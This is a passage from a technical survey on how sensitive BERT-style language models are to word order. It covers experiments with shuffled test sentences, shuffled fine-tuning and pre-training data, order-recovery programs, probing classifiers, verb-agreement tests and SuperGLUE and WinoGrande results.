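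Fine-tuning can also make the models more sensitive to word order. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on the GLUE tasks as usual. Sensitivity scores rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. This greater sensitivity brought little gain in accuracy on ordinary sentences, which rose by one point on RTE and by less than 0.2 on QQP, MRPC and QNLI, and fell slightly on SST-2.

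### Scrambled inference problems

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, shuffled test sentences so that no two neighbouring words stayed together. A fine-tuned RoBERTa gave 79.4% of MNLI examples the same label as before shuffling, compared with 33% expected by chance. Sorting the words alphabetically gave almost the same figure.

Masked language modelling does not seem to cause this insensitivity. Gupta and colleagues tested ESIM, an older network with no pre-training beyond word vectors. Across nine ways of damaging the input, some of which removed or replaced words, ESIM kept its prediction 73.5% of the time, compared with 71.7% for RoBERTa. ESIM reads words in sequence, so building word order into the design did not help either.

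In *UnNatural Language Inference*, a separate paper from the pre-training study, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each MNLI example in 100 different ways. For 98.7% of examples, a larger RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 versions. That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because 100 random guesses among three labels would almost certainly include a correct one.

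A stricter and more informative measure in the same paper separates the examples RoBERTa classified correctly in normal order from those it got wrong. RoBERTa gave the correct label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions in the first group and 38.3% in the second. A model that ignored word order would score 100% and 0%, so RoBERTa does respond to order, but usually not enough to change its answer. Results on a Chinese dataset were similar.

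People find such problems much harder. Gupta and colleagues' crowd workers labelled 35% of damaged inference examples correctly, against 77% of intact ones. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, two experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 shuffled examples. Both comparisons favour the model, though, because the crowd workers also saw inputs with missing or replaced words, and the experts saw only shuffled examples that RoBERTa had labelled correctly.

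Models can learn to reject scrambled input. When Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label to MNLI, RoBERTa recognised 97% of the damaged examples, while its accuracy on intact ones fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) used the same idea and found that the ability transferred from MNLI to ANLI, a harder inference dataset. These networks can therefore use information about word order, but ordinary fine-tuning does little to make them use it.

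### Shuffled sentences in fine-tuning

Shuffling only the test sentences removes information and also gives the model a kind of text it did not see in fine-tuning. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, reduced this mismatch by shuffling the fine-tuning data as well, with a new random order on each pass. BERT's accuracy then fell from 84.2% to 79.8% on MNLI and from 90.6% to 86.2% on QNLI. The CoLA score dropped much further, from 50.7 to 14.3. Hessel and Schofield also removed capital letters and punctuation, which may account for some of the loss.

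The GLUE baseline that averages word vectors scored 56.0% on MNLI, about 24 points below BERT fine-tuned and tested on shuffled text. Some of BERT's advantage comes from its more powerful network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training.

The losses were uneven on GLUE's diagnostic set, which sorts inference problems by linguistic phenomenon. On double negation, as in "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", the model's correlation with the correct labels fell from 31.7 to −4.3. On quantifiers such as "all" and "some", it fell from 61.8 to 46.1. These phenomena are too rare in the main tasks to affect the GLUE average much.

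### Crossing fine-tuning order with test order

Sinha and colleagues took models pre-trained on natural or word-shuffled text, fine-tuned them on either ordinary or shuffled examples, and tested each model on both kinds of example. The shuffled test set contained 100 random orders of every example. The table gives accuracy, except for CoLA, where it gives Matthews correlation times 100.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Test | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | RTE | PAWS | CoLA |
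|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | natural | natural | 86.1 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 73.6 | 94.5 | 52.4 |
| Natural | natural | shuffled | 68.1 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 56.7 | 62.2 | 4.8 |
| Natural | shuffled | natural | 83.0 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 57.9 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| Natural | shuffled | shuffled | 80.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 1.4 |
| Word-shuffled | natural | natural | 82.6 | 89.1 | 90.4 | 68.5 | 89.7 | 31.1 |
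| Word-shuffled | natural | shuffled | 76.7 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 65.8 | 62.9 | 23.1 |
| Word-shuffled | shuffled | natural | 79.9 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 24.5 |
| Word-shuffled | shuffled | shuffled | 79.8 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 22.4 |

On MNLI, the natural model loses 18 points when only the test sentences are shuffled, but 6 when the fine-tuning sentences are shuffled too. Two thirds of the original loss therefore came from the mismatch between fine-tuning and testing, and only the remaining third is evidence that the task needs word order. Experiments that shuffle only the test data, such as Pham and colleagues', can make a task look more dependent on word order than it is.

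The two models also score almost the same on MNLI, 80.0 and 79.8, when the fine-tuning and test data are both shuffled. In normal order, the natural model leads by 3.4 points. Its leads of more than 3 points on QNLI and SST-2 also disappear with shuffling. On these tasks, natural pre-training seems to beat shuffled pre-training mainly because it helps the model use the word order of the task's sentences.

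QNLI comes closest to needing no word order. The word-shuffled model scores between 87.2 and 89.1 on it in all four conditions. Because order matters so little for this task, the model doesn't need to learn much about it in either pre-training or fine-tuning.

On PAWS, by contrast, the word-shuffled model clearly uses word order. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scores 89.7 on ordinary sentences but only 62.9 on shuffled ones, not far above the baseline of about 56. Its pre-training text contained very little word order, so it must have learned most of this from the 49,000 fine-tuning examples. When those examples are shuffled as well, it scores only 73.3 on ordinary sentences. The natural model does no better, scoring 72.0 with a standard deviation of 14 points across runs. What the natural model learned about word order in pre-training does not reliably help when fine-tuning does not require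 it.

CoLA also requires word order, but the word-shuffled model appears to learn much less about it from CoLA's 8,500 examples. It scores 31.1 on ordinary sentences and still 23.1 on shuffled ones, so most of its score must come from the words themselves, perhaps from verb forms that do not fit. The natural model's score drops to almost zero when either the fine-tuning or the test data is shuffled. CoLA scores are very noisy, so this comparison is only rough.

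The results for RTE are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues count it among the tasks most reliant on word order, because the natural model loses about 15 points when the fine-tuning data is shuffled. The word-shuffled model loses less than 4 points in any condition. The two models probably differ because 2,500 examples are too few for the natural model to adapt to scrambled text, which the word-shuffled model was already pre-trained on. Sinha and colleagues similarly explain why the natural model scores lower on ordinary RTE, MRPC and CoLA sentences after shuffled fine-tuning.

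If fine-tuning supplies the word order missing from shuffled pre-training, natural pre-training should help most when fine-tuning examples are scarce. Sinha and colleagues tested this by measuring how many bits each model needs to encode a task's labels as the number of training examples grows from 64 to 10,000. A model that learns the task from fewer examples needs fewer bits. The natural model needed the fewest on every task, and by a large margin on RTE, CoLA and PAWS. On PAWS, its lead shrank with more fine-tuning.

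### Redundant order

A model could also be insensitive to order because the words alone usually make the meaning clear. For example, "ate", "mouse" and "cheese" suggest only one plausible event. On this view, word order mostly repeats information the words already convey, so a model that performs well on shuffled sentences may still understand them.

*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) tested this with IBIS, a program that tries to restore the order of scrambled words. IBIS starts from a random order, cuts the sentence in several places and rearranges the pieces. It keeps the new order if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability, then repeats the process. This method can find only the most probable order, which is not always the original one.

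They fine-tuned BERT on ordinary GLUE data and tested it on sentences in their original order, in random order, and in the order IBIS inferred.

| Test order | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Random | 65.5 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 56.5 | 0.4 |
| Inferred by IBIS | 79.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 64.8 | 39.2 |

On MNLI, random order lowers the score by 18.2 points, and the inferred order recovers 13.9 of them, or 76%. IBIS receives only the words, so those points did not depend on information found only in the original order. The remaining loss of 4.3 points is close to the 4.4 in Hessel and Schofield's experiment and not far from the 6.1 in the crossed design. These three methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that word order adds only about 4 to 6 points on MNLI for a model with ordinary pre-training.

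Word order can often be recovered outside GLUE as well. When GPT-2 was given some earlier context and the last seven tokens of a passage in unknown order, it ranked the true order first among 5,040 possible orders 83% of the time. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) found that people and a language model could identify who did what to whom without word order in about 85% to 90% of sentences sampled from a range of languages.

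Three people compared IBIS's versions of Wikipedia sentences with the originals. For sentences under 20 words, they judged more than half of the versions to have the same or a similar meaning, but that share fell sharply as sentences got longer. In one failure, IBIS turned an essay by Mao Zedong that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin into an essay by Marx and Lenin that furthered a thesis of Mao. Whitammer and colleagues warn against applying their findings to other languages without new experiments.

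Redundancy helps explain why shuffled pre-training does so little damage, since scrambled sentences still contain most of the evidence about who did what. But this redundancy does not show that BERT reconstructs sentences internally. IBIS relies on GPT-2, which learned normal English order from ordinary text, and BERT's 18-point loss on randomly ordered MNLI sentences suggests that it cannot restore word order well by itself.

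Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, found evidence both that word order can be redundant and that models can simply ignore it. They used mutual information to estimate how much a scrambled sentence reveals about the original. As redundancy predicts, the model generally kept its prediction more often when the scrambled sentence revealed more. On RTE, agreement between the predictions for original and scrambled sentences fell to near chance when the order was hard to recover. On SST-2, predictions hardly changed even then, which redundancy cannot explain but reliance on a few sentiment words can.

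### Shuffled reasoning text

A related effect appears in current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled all the words in a model's reasoning, then had the same model answer immediately. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point for OLMo-3.1-32B (78.0% to 77.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (88.7% to 89.7%), but fell from 91.3% to 62.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. Without any reasoning text, the three models scored between 0% and 4%.

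This is a much easier test than classifying a scrambled sentence, because the reasoning usually contains the final answer. When the experimenters masked the answer wherever it occurred, GPT-OSS-120B lost 18 points even with the words in their original order, and masking all the digits reduced its accuracy to zero. On programming problems, where the model must write working code rather than pick out a number, shuffling the words cut accuracy from 50–63% to 0.3–31%. The models also read from left to right and received no fine-tuning on the task. The results therefore show that a model can find an answer in disordered text, but they are little evidence of whether it could have learned to reason from such text.

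## What models trained on shuffled text still know about word order

A network without position embeddings benefits far less from pre-training than the word-shuffled model does, even on QNLI, which needs hardly any word order. If pre-training helped mainly by teaching which words appear together, the two should benefit almost as much as each other. Either the shuffled text still contains some useful order, or the position-free network fails for another reason. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, looked for information about word order inside the models that Sinha and colleagues had released.

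### Two tests on frozen vectors

Both tests use ordinary English sentences of up to 30 tokens. Abdou and colleagues ran each sentence through a frozen model and took every word's vector from the last layer. In the first test, a linear classifier used the vectors of two words from a sentence to predict which word came first. In the second, a linear regression predicted a word's position from its vector. The regression was tested only on words that were absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising that "the", for example, tends to come early.

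The table gives accuracy for the first test, where guessing scores 50, and R² for the second. R² is the share of the variation in position that the regression explains.

| Pre-training | Which word came first (2,000 training examples) | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples | Position (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 81.5 | 81.7 | 80.4 | 0.68 |
| Shuffled words | 66.0 | 65.0 | 71.8 | 0.60 |
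| Natural text, no position embeddings | 50.4 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 0.03 |

Abdou and colleagues' results establish that position information survives all 12 layers of the word-shuffled model, so fine-tuning can use it. But their conclusion that shuffled models contain "substantial information about the original word order" is too strong. RoBERTa adds a position embedding to every token before the first layer, and the test sentences were in normal order. A network that only passed these embeddings up to the last layer would do well on both tests without having learned anything about English. Running the tests on an untrained network with position embeddings, or on the model trained on randomly drawn words, would check for this, but the paper reports neither.

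### Traces of order in the shuffled text

In perfectly shuffled text, keeping track of positions would hardly help a network predict hidden words. The corpus that Sinha and colleagues used was not perfectly shuffled, mainly because their program moved whole words and the tokenizer split them into pieces afterwards. Take the sentence "the flightless bird sleeps", and suppose that the tokenizer splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". Shuffling the words first might give "bird sleeps flightless the", which the tokenizer turns into

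bird / sleeps / flight / less / the.

Splitting first and then shuffling the five pieces might give

less / sleeps / the / flight / bird.

In the first version, "less" comes directly after "flight" wherever "flightless" occurs in the corpus. If "less" is hidden, the best clue is the token just before the blank, and the network needs position embeddings to find it. In the second version, the two pieces are adjacent only by chance.

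Shuffling also leaves some pairs of neighbouring words intact by chance. In a random order of *n* words, each original pair has a 1 in *n* chance of staying together in the same order. On average, a quarter of the pairs survive in a four-word sentence and 5% in a twenty-word one. The rule that no word may stay in its original place changes these odds slightly, and in a three-word sentence it means one pair always survives. "Dogs chase cats" can only become "chase cats dogs" or "cats dogs chase", and each keeps one of the two original pairs.

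Sinha and colleagues used BLEU to measure how much word order survived shuffling in a million sentences. BLEU is a score from machine translation that counts the runs of words two texts share and is 1 for identical texts. The word-shuffled corpus scored 0.49 when they counted single words and pairs, and 0.04 when they counted runs of up to four words. The first figure overstates how much order is left because shuffling keeps all the single words.

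The last trace is a link between sentence length and vocabulary. Typical sentence length varies with the kind of writing, and some words, such as "thank", often occur in short, fixed phrases. Shuffling words within sentences preserves both patterns. If each input is one sentence, a token in thirtieth place must belong to a sentence of at least thirty tokens, which makes some words more likely than others. The network can use position embeddings to exploit this link, but the link teaches it no grammar. The effect may be weaker in the full-size models, because RoBERTa's usual training setup packs several sentences into each input.

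### Small models that separate the traces

To separate these effects, Abdou and colleagues trained much smaller versions of RoBERTa on 100,000 sentences from books. Each model had one attention head per layer and vectors a twelfth of the usual length, and was trained for one day on one GPU. Models this small are too weak for GLUE, so the researchers instead computed the correlation between the position embeddings for every pair of positions. If position is useless for predicting words, these embeddings should be uncorrelated.

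| Training text | Correlations between position embeddings |
|---|---|
| Words shuffled, then split into pieces | clear pattern, with bands of stronger and weaker correlation |
| Words split into pieces, then shuffled | clear pattern, no bands |
| Pieces drawn at random from the whole corpus, sentence lengths unchanged | none |
| Pieces drawn at random, with different vocabularies for short and long sentences | pattern returns |

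The bands appear only when the pieces of a word stay together, and Abdou and colleagues think the bands reflect attention to neighbouring tokens. The full-size shuffled models have similar bands. The researchers also counted the pairs of tokens that survive shuffling by accident and found many more after shuffling words than after shuffling pieces, but they did not run a separate experiment on these pairs.

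The last corpus in the table has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, divided into two halves with about the same total frequency. Short sentences drew 80% of their tokens from one half, and long sentences drew 80% from the other. The tokens in these sentences are in no meaningful order, but the position embeddings became correlated anyway. Correlated position embeddings are therefore not evidence that a model has learned English word order.

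Differences in attention between the full-size models fit the word-piece explanation. For 100 sentences, Abdou and colleagues measured the distance from each token to the token it attended to most. In the word-shuffled model, that token was often a direct neighbour, even in the first layer, while distances in the position-free model were spread much more evenly. Shuffling words instead of pieces produced a similar difference between the small models. The word-shuffled model thus starts fine-tuning with a mechanism for combining neighbouring words, which should help it learn from the labelled examples how "not" affects the word after it.

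### Why the position-free model does so badly

Much of the position-free model's weakness comes from its inability to tell blanks apart, which has little to do with English word order. Every blank has the same word embedding, so without position embeddings the network computes the same vector for all of them. An input of 512 tokens contains about 61 blanks, and the network must make the same prediction for each. At best, it can predict the mix of words missing from the whole passage.

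Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) found in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* that position information matters more to BERT as more words are hidden. They used an artificial language generated by a grammar with known probabilities, so they could calculate the ideal prediction for a hidden word with and without knowing the order of the visible words. With one word hidden, BERT did about equally well with and without position embeddings. As they hid more words, the version without position embeddings fell further behind. Its predictions stayed close to the ideal for unordered words, so it did not reconstruct the order from co-occurrence. The artificial language has a fixed word order, so the size of the effect may differ in natural languages.

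Sinha and colleagues' position-free model, like the one Haviv and colleagues trained, seems to have largely failed to learn its pre-training task. On ordinary text, it had the highest perplexity of all their main pre-trained models, higher even than the model trained on randomly drawn words. Its poor GLUE scores are therefore weak evidence of how useful co-occurrence is to a network that can learn it properly.

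Restoring position embeddings for fine-tuning does little to help the model. Abdou and colleagues gave it new, random ones just before fine-tuning on five GLUE tasks, and scores improved only on MNLI. Adding random noise also raised the MNLI score slightly, so they attribute the improvement to a general benefit of training with noise. Fixed position vectors computed from sine and cosine waves did not help either. Replacing the natural model's own position embeddings with these fixed vectors lowered its scores significantly. Apparently, a network's layers have to learn during pre-training how to use a particular set of position embeddings, and the fine-tuning tasks have too few examples to teach this.

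The word-shuffled model has several advantages that do not depend on normal word order. It can tell blanks apart, use nearby tokens to infer which sentence a blank belongs to, and complete a split word from the piece next to it. It also starts fine-tuning with layers that can already use positions. The model trained on words shuffled across 512 tokens cannot match blanks to sentences in this way, but it still does far better than the position-free model. Words remain intact in its training text, and it has position embeddings throughout.

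### One random seed for every sentence

Sinha and colleagues had already tested for a different leak. To make their corpus reproducible, they used the same random seed for every sentence, so every sentence of a given length was shuffled the same way. In the shuffled *Datura* sentence, which has eleven words, the original ninth and tenth words come first, followed by the second and third. The same shuffle turns "My old dog slept beside our fire until two children came" into "two children old dog our slept until beside My came fire". A network that learned this rearrangement could restore the order of every eleven-word sentence in the corpus.

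As a check, they pre-trained another model on a corpus shuffled with varying seeds. If the first model had relied on the fixed rearrangements, the new one should have scored lower. Its average over the seven accuracy tasks was 85.7, against 85.3 for the first model. PAWS rose from 89.7 to 92.0, halving the gap to the model trained on unshuffled text, and the other six scores changed by less than half a point. The first model may have learned false regularities from the fixed rearrangements that fine-tuning then had to undo, although the paper does not test this.

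The paper is not entirely clear about how much the seeds varied. The text describes a different seed for every sentence, but the caption of the results table describes a different one for each of the five parts of the corpus. If the caption is right, each sentence length would still have only about five possible rearrangements. Even so, learning five rules is harder than learning one, and the scores did not fall.

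The control makes it very unlikely that the GLUE results depend on decoding a fixed rearrangement. It does not prove, as Sinha and colleagues say it does, that the model has difficulty reconstructing sentences during pre-training, because a network could guess a likely order from the words themselves, whatever the seed. Changing the seed also doesn't remove any of the traces that Abdou and colleagues found. Word pieces stay together, short sentences keep some of their original pairs, and sentence length remains linked to vocabulary.

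### Dependency parsing with trained probes

Sinha and colleagues also used probes to test whether the models trained on shuffled text represent grammar. Their main task was dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" depend on "chased", and each "the" depends on the noun after it. The score is the percentage of words the probe links correctly.

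The probe comes from *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020). It is a standard parser without the component that reads the whole sentence, so information about context has to come from the frozen vectors. Sinha and colleagues trained a linear version and a small neural network version on two collections of parsed sentences, one from the web and one from newspapers.

| Pre-training | Web text, neural probe | Web text, linear probe | News text, neural probe | News text, linear probe |
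|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 80.4 | 66.3 | 87.0 | 66.5 |
| Shuffled runs of 4 words | 78.0 | 65.6 | 85.6 | 66.5 |
| Shuffled runs of 3 words | 77.8 | 64.9 | 85.9 | 66.1 |
| Shuffled runs of 2 words | 78.2 | 65.0 | 84.7 | 64.7 |
| Shuffled words | 69.3 | 56.2 | 79.4 | 57.2 |
| Random words, natural frequency | 74.2 | 65.7 | 80.1 | 57.3 |

The model in the last row was pre-trained on randomly drawn words, so it cannot have learned how English sentences fit together. Yet on web text it scores five points higher than the word-shuffled model with the neural probe, and almost matches the natural model with the linear one. The order of the random-word and word-shuffled models is uncertain, because the standard deviation is 6 points for the word-shuffled model with the neural probe and 7 for the random-word model with the linear one. But noise cannot explain how the random-word model reaches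 74% without having learned syntax.

### How a probe can succeed without help from the model

The probe learns from thousands of correctly parsed sentences in normal order (12,543 in the web collection). If the frozen vectors encode each word and its position, the probe can learn that "the" depends on the next noun. A high score may therefore reflect what the probe learned from its own training data.

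The differences between models nearly disappear with a more powerful parser. Sinha and colleagues tried one with its own layers for processing the whole sentence. On web text, it scored 90.9 with vectors from the natural model, 91.2 with those from the word-shuffled model and 90.5 with those from the random-word model. The parser's developers had reported nearly the same accuracy with and without BERT.

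A probe can also score well on an easier task, part-of-speech tagging, with little help from the model. Pimentel and colleagues found that looking up each word's label in a dictionary built from the training data gives the right part of speech for 86% of English words. On the same collection of web text, the neural probe reaches 88.6% with the word-shuffled model and 89.1% with the random-word model, at most about three points above the dictionary. It reaches 93.7% with the natural model.

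Pimentel and colleagues tried to correct for the probe's own ability by training many probes of different complexity. They measured complexity by how well a probe can memorise scrambled labels, then calculated the area under the curve of best accuracy against complexity. For English dependency parsing, this area was 0.39 when each word had a random vector and 0.54 for the public RoBERTa. With the same method, Sinha and colleagues obtained 0.53 for their natural model, 0.49 for the word-shuffled model and 0.51 for the random-word model. Most of the improvement over random vectors therefore doesn't require training on real sentences. Position embeddings probably account for much of this improvement, since random word vectors carry no position information.

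*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed another check, which gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary answer and trains the same probe to reproduce these answers. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. In the paper's dependency experiment, the arbitrary rule attached each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

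The test used ELMo, a pre-trained network older than BERT. A neural probe linked 92.5% of words correctly from the vectors of ELMo's first trained layer. It got 86.5% right when an untrained network processed ELMo's basic word vectors instead. The probe did 9 points better on the arbitrary task than on the real one, so its score is poor evidence of grammatical knowledge in the network.

The choice of arbitrary control task affects the result. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's design gives "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb, which favours pure memorisation and does not resemble natural language. Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to other shortcuts. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes one that a probe can solve only by recovering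 a vector's position in the text. A similar control would suit the dependency probes, because position is one of the main clues they can use.

Abdou and colleagues repeated the parsing test with a simpler probe that compares pairs of vectors directly, and sorted the results by the distance between the linked words. The word-shuffled model came closest to the model trained on natural text when the linked words were neighbours, while the position-free model's deficit grew almost steadily with distance. They suggest that the word-shuffled model does well on neighbours because it already tends to attend to them. It could learn this habit from intact word pieces without learning how English words combine.

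### Probes for swapped words and clauses

Sinha and colleagues also ran the ten probes of SentEval, a toolkit that tests what a classifier can recover from a single vector for a whole sentence. The table gives accuracy for eight of them.

| What the probe must determine | Natural text | Shuffled runs of 2 words | Shuffled words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | 78.9 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
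| Which of a set of words it contains | 31.8 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 36.6 |
| Depth of its grammatical tree | 36.0 | 41.4 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| Its top-level phrases | 78.3 | 74.3 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 85.1 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 81.8 | 75.4 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Whether two clauses have changed places | 70.9 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 56.3 |

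The word-shuffled model matches or beats the natural model on half of these tasks. Most of those can be solved largely from the words themselves, since a form such as "walked" shows the tense wherever it appears. The natural model scores low on sentence length and word content but does best after fine-tuning, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a model is.

Unlike the others, the last two tasks require a judgement about word order itself. Guessing would score 50, and the word-shuffled model does only about one point better than the model trained on random words. The natural model scores 81.8 on detecting swapped neighbours, even though its probe also uses a single vector, which may leave out information that the vectors of individual words contain. The word-shuffled model therefore seems to have learned very little about normal English word order, despite the traces of it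 in its training text. Keeping pairs of words together during shuffling raises the score for swapped neighbours from 58.4 to 75.4.

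## Tests on which shuffled pre-training costs more

If pre-training on shuffled text teaches a network little about normal English word order, the network should do worse on tasks that need this knowledge, unless fine-tuning supplies it. GLUE rarely tests this, because most of its tasks depend little on word order and come with thousands of labelled examples in normal order. The network falls further behind when researchers skip fine-tuning, choose harder tasks, provide few examples, or measure how well it predicts text.

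### Verb agreement without fine-tuning

English verbs agree with their subjects, and finding the subject usually requires word order. Sinha and colleagues tested agreement by hiding the verb in sentences such as "The letters from the lawyer arrive late" and comparing the probabilities that the pre-trained network assigned to "arrive" and "arrives". The network passes if it gives "arrive" the higher probability. The nearest noun, "lawyer", is singular, so the network has to connect the verb to "letters" instead. This requires word order, because swapping the two nouns would make "arrives" correct. Unlike a trained probe, the test involves no further training, so the network cannot learn word order from labelled examples.

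The sentences came from three existing sets. Linzen and colleagues collected theirs from Wikipedia, with at least one noun between the subject and the verb. Marvin and Linzen constructed pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to cover particular constructions. Gulordava and colleagues replaced words with random ones of the same part of speech and form, which produces grammatical but meaningless sentences. Random guessing would score 50 on all three sets.

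| Pre-training | Linzen and colleagues | Marvin and Linzen | Gulordava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 91.2 | 88.1 | 68.7 |
| Shuffled runs of 4 words | 66.9 | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| Shuffled runs of 2 words | 61.3 | 74.0 | 60.2 |
| Shuffled words | 59.0 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| Random words | 65.4 | 50.1 | 60.9 |

On the Wikipedia sentences, the natural model scores 41.2 points above chance and the word-shuffled model scores 9.0 points above, which is 22% of the natural model's margin. On Marvin and Linzen's sentences, the word-shuffled model reaches 54% of the natural model's margin. A model pre-trained with runs of four words kept together retains 94% of the average gain on GLUE and PAWS, but only 41% of the natural model's margin on the Wikipedia sentences.

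The drop in accuracy from shuffling depends on the construction. On Marvin and Linzen's simplest sentences, the word-shuffled model chose the right verb form 86.0% of the time, against 95.3% for the natural model. When a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, as in "the singer that the critics admire smiles", the word-shuffled model's accuracy fell to 60.2% and the natural model's to 90.0%.

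The average score on the Gulordava sentences is misleading because it hides the gap between the natural and word-shuffled models. On sentences with no distracting noun, the natural model scores 79.4 and the word-shuffled model 53.7. With one distracting noun the scores are 72.8 and 70.8, and with two they are 55.6 and 81.5. The scores for two distracting nouns are all consistent with a group of just nine sentences, yet this group seems to make up about a third of the overall average.

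The random-word model's accuracy of 65.4 on the Wikipedia sentences is also odd, since its training text contained no grammar. A model passes an item if it gives the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one, however small both probabilities are. On sentences with one distracting noun, the natural model gave the correct form 25 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, compared with 0.08 points for the word-shuffled model and close to zero for the random-word model. An accuracy somewhat above 50 is therefore weak evidence of grammatical knowledge.

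The test also disadvantages the shuffled models because its sentences are in normal word order, which was rare in their training data. The models trained on shuffled runs of two, three or four words predicted hidden words best in text shuffled the same way. Their low agreement scores show that they lack knowledge of normal English, but don't measure how quickly they could learn it.

### SuperGLUE and WinoGrande

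On some tasks a large gap remains even after fine-tuning. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Abdou and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a large collection of pronoun problems. They did not report scores for random initialisation, so the share of gain retained, in the last column of the table, uses the random-word model as the baseline instead. Scores are F1 for CommitmentBank, MultiRC and ReCoRD, and accuracy for the rest.

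| Task | What the model must do | Natural text | Shuffled words | Random words | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer to a question about a passage | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.6 | 89% |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a summary of a news article | 73.5 | 61.1 | 31.0 | 71% |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 61.6 | 59.7 | 56.1 | 65% |
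| CommitmentBank | Decide whether a writer is committed to an embedded statement | 88.2 | 79.7 | 65.6 | 62% |
| Words in Context | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 67.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 56% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.7 | 52% |
| WinoGrande | Work out whom or what a sentence refers to | 62.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 36% |
| Winograd schemas | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.1 | none |
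| GLUE and PAWS, mean of seven tasks | | 88.7 | 85.3 | 70.1 | 82% |

Abdou and colleagues divide the tasks by the size of the drop. Scores fall by an average of 1.75 points on COPA and MultiRC, about as little as on GLUE, and by 8.1 on the other six. Measuring the drop as a share of the natural model's lead over the random-word model suggests a different division. On COPA the drop is only 1.9 points, but the lead is just 5.5, so about a third of it disappears. On ReCoRD the drop is 12.4 points, yet 71% of the lead remains.

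The model retains the most on MultiRC when scored by F1, which gives credit for individual answer options. On a stricter measure, the percentage of questions with every option marked correctly, the score falls from 21.9% to 15.0%, and the model retains 55%. Each score averages only three runs, and some tasks have few training examples, so the exact retained shares are uncertain. Even so, the retained share is below the GLUE and PAWS average on seven of the eight tasks, and also on MultiRC by the stricter measure.

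Keeping runs of four words together when shuffling raises the CommitmentBank score to 87.9, close to the score with normal word order. The ReCoRD score rises only to 64.6, and the Words in Context score does not rise. Some tasks therefore seem to depend mainly on local word order, and others on relations that span more of the sentence or passage.

### Why pronoun problems need word order

Abdou and colleagues illustrate the Winograd schemas with the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out who "he" is, a reader has to identify Sid as the person explaining and Mark as the listener, and see that "he" is trying to convince "him." Someone who explains a theory usually wants to convince the listener, so "he" is Sid.

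Swapping the names gives "Mark explained his theory to Sid but he couldn't convince him." The words are the same, but "he" now refers to Mark. A model that ignored word order would have to give the same answer to both sentences, so it would get exactly one right. Co-occurrence does not help either, because neither name is more closely associated with explaining or convincing.

On the Winograd schemas, the natural model scores 73.5 and the word-shuffled model 62.9. Although 62.9 is well above 50, it is no better than the scores of the position-free model (63.1) and the random-word model (65.1), so the word-shuffled model shows no sign of having learned to resolve the pronouns in these schemas.

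WinoGrande gives two options per problem, so chance is 50%, and the share of the above-chance score that survives is

(55.7 − 50) / (62.9 − 50) = 5.7 / 12.9 = 44%.

The same calculation for the six GLUE tasks scored by accuracy, with chance at 50% for tasks with two answers and 33% for tasks with three, gives shares from 78% for RTE to 99% for QQP, with a mean of 91%. However, chance is a generous baseline for GLUE. With the random-word model as the baseline instead, the shares are 36% for WinoGrande and 82% for GLUE and PAWS together. On either measure, shuffled pre-training retains less than half as large a share on WinoGrande as on the other tasks.

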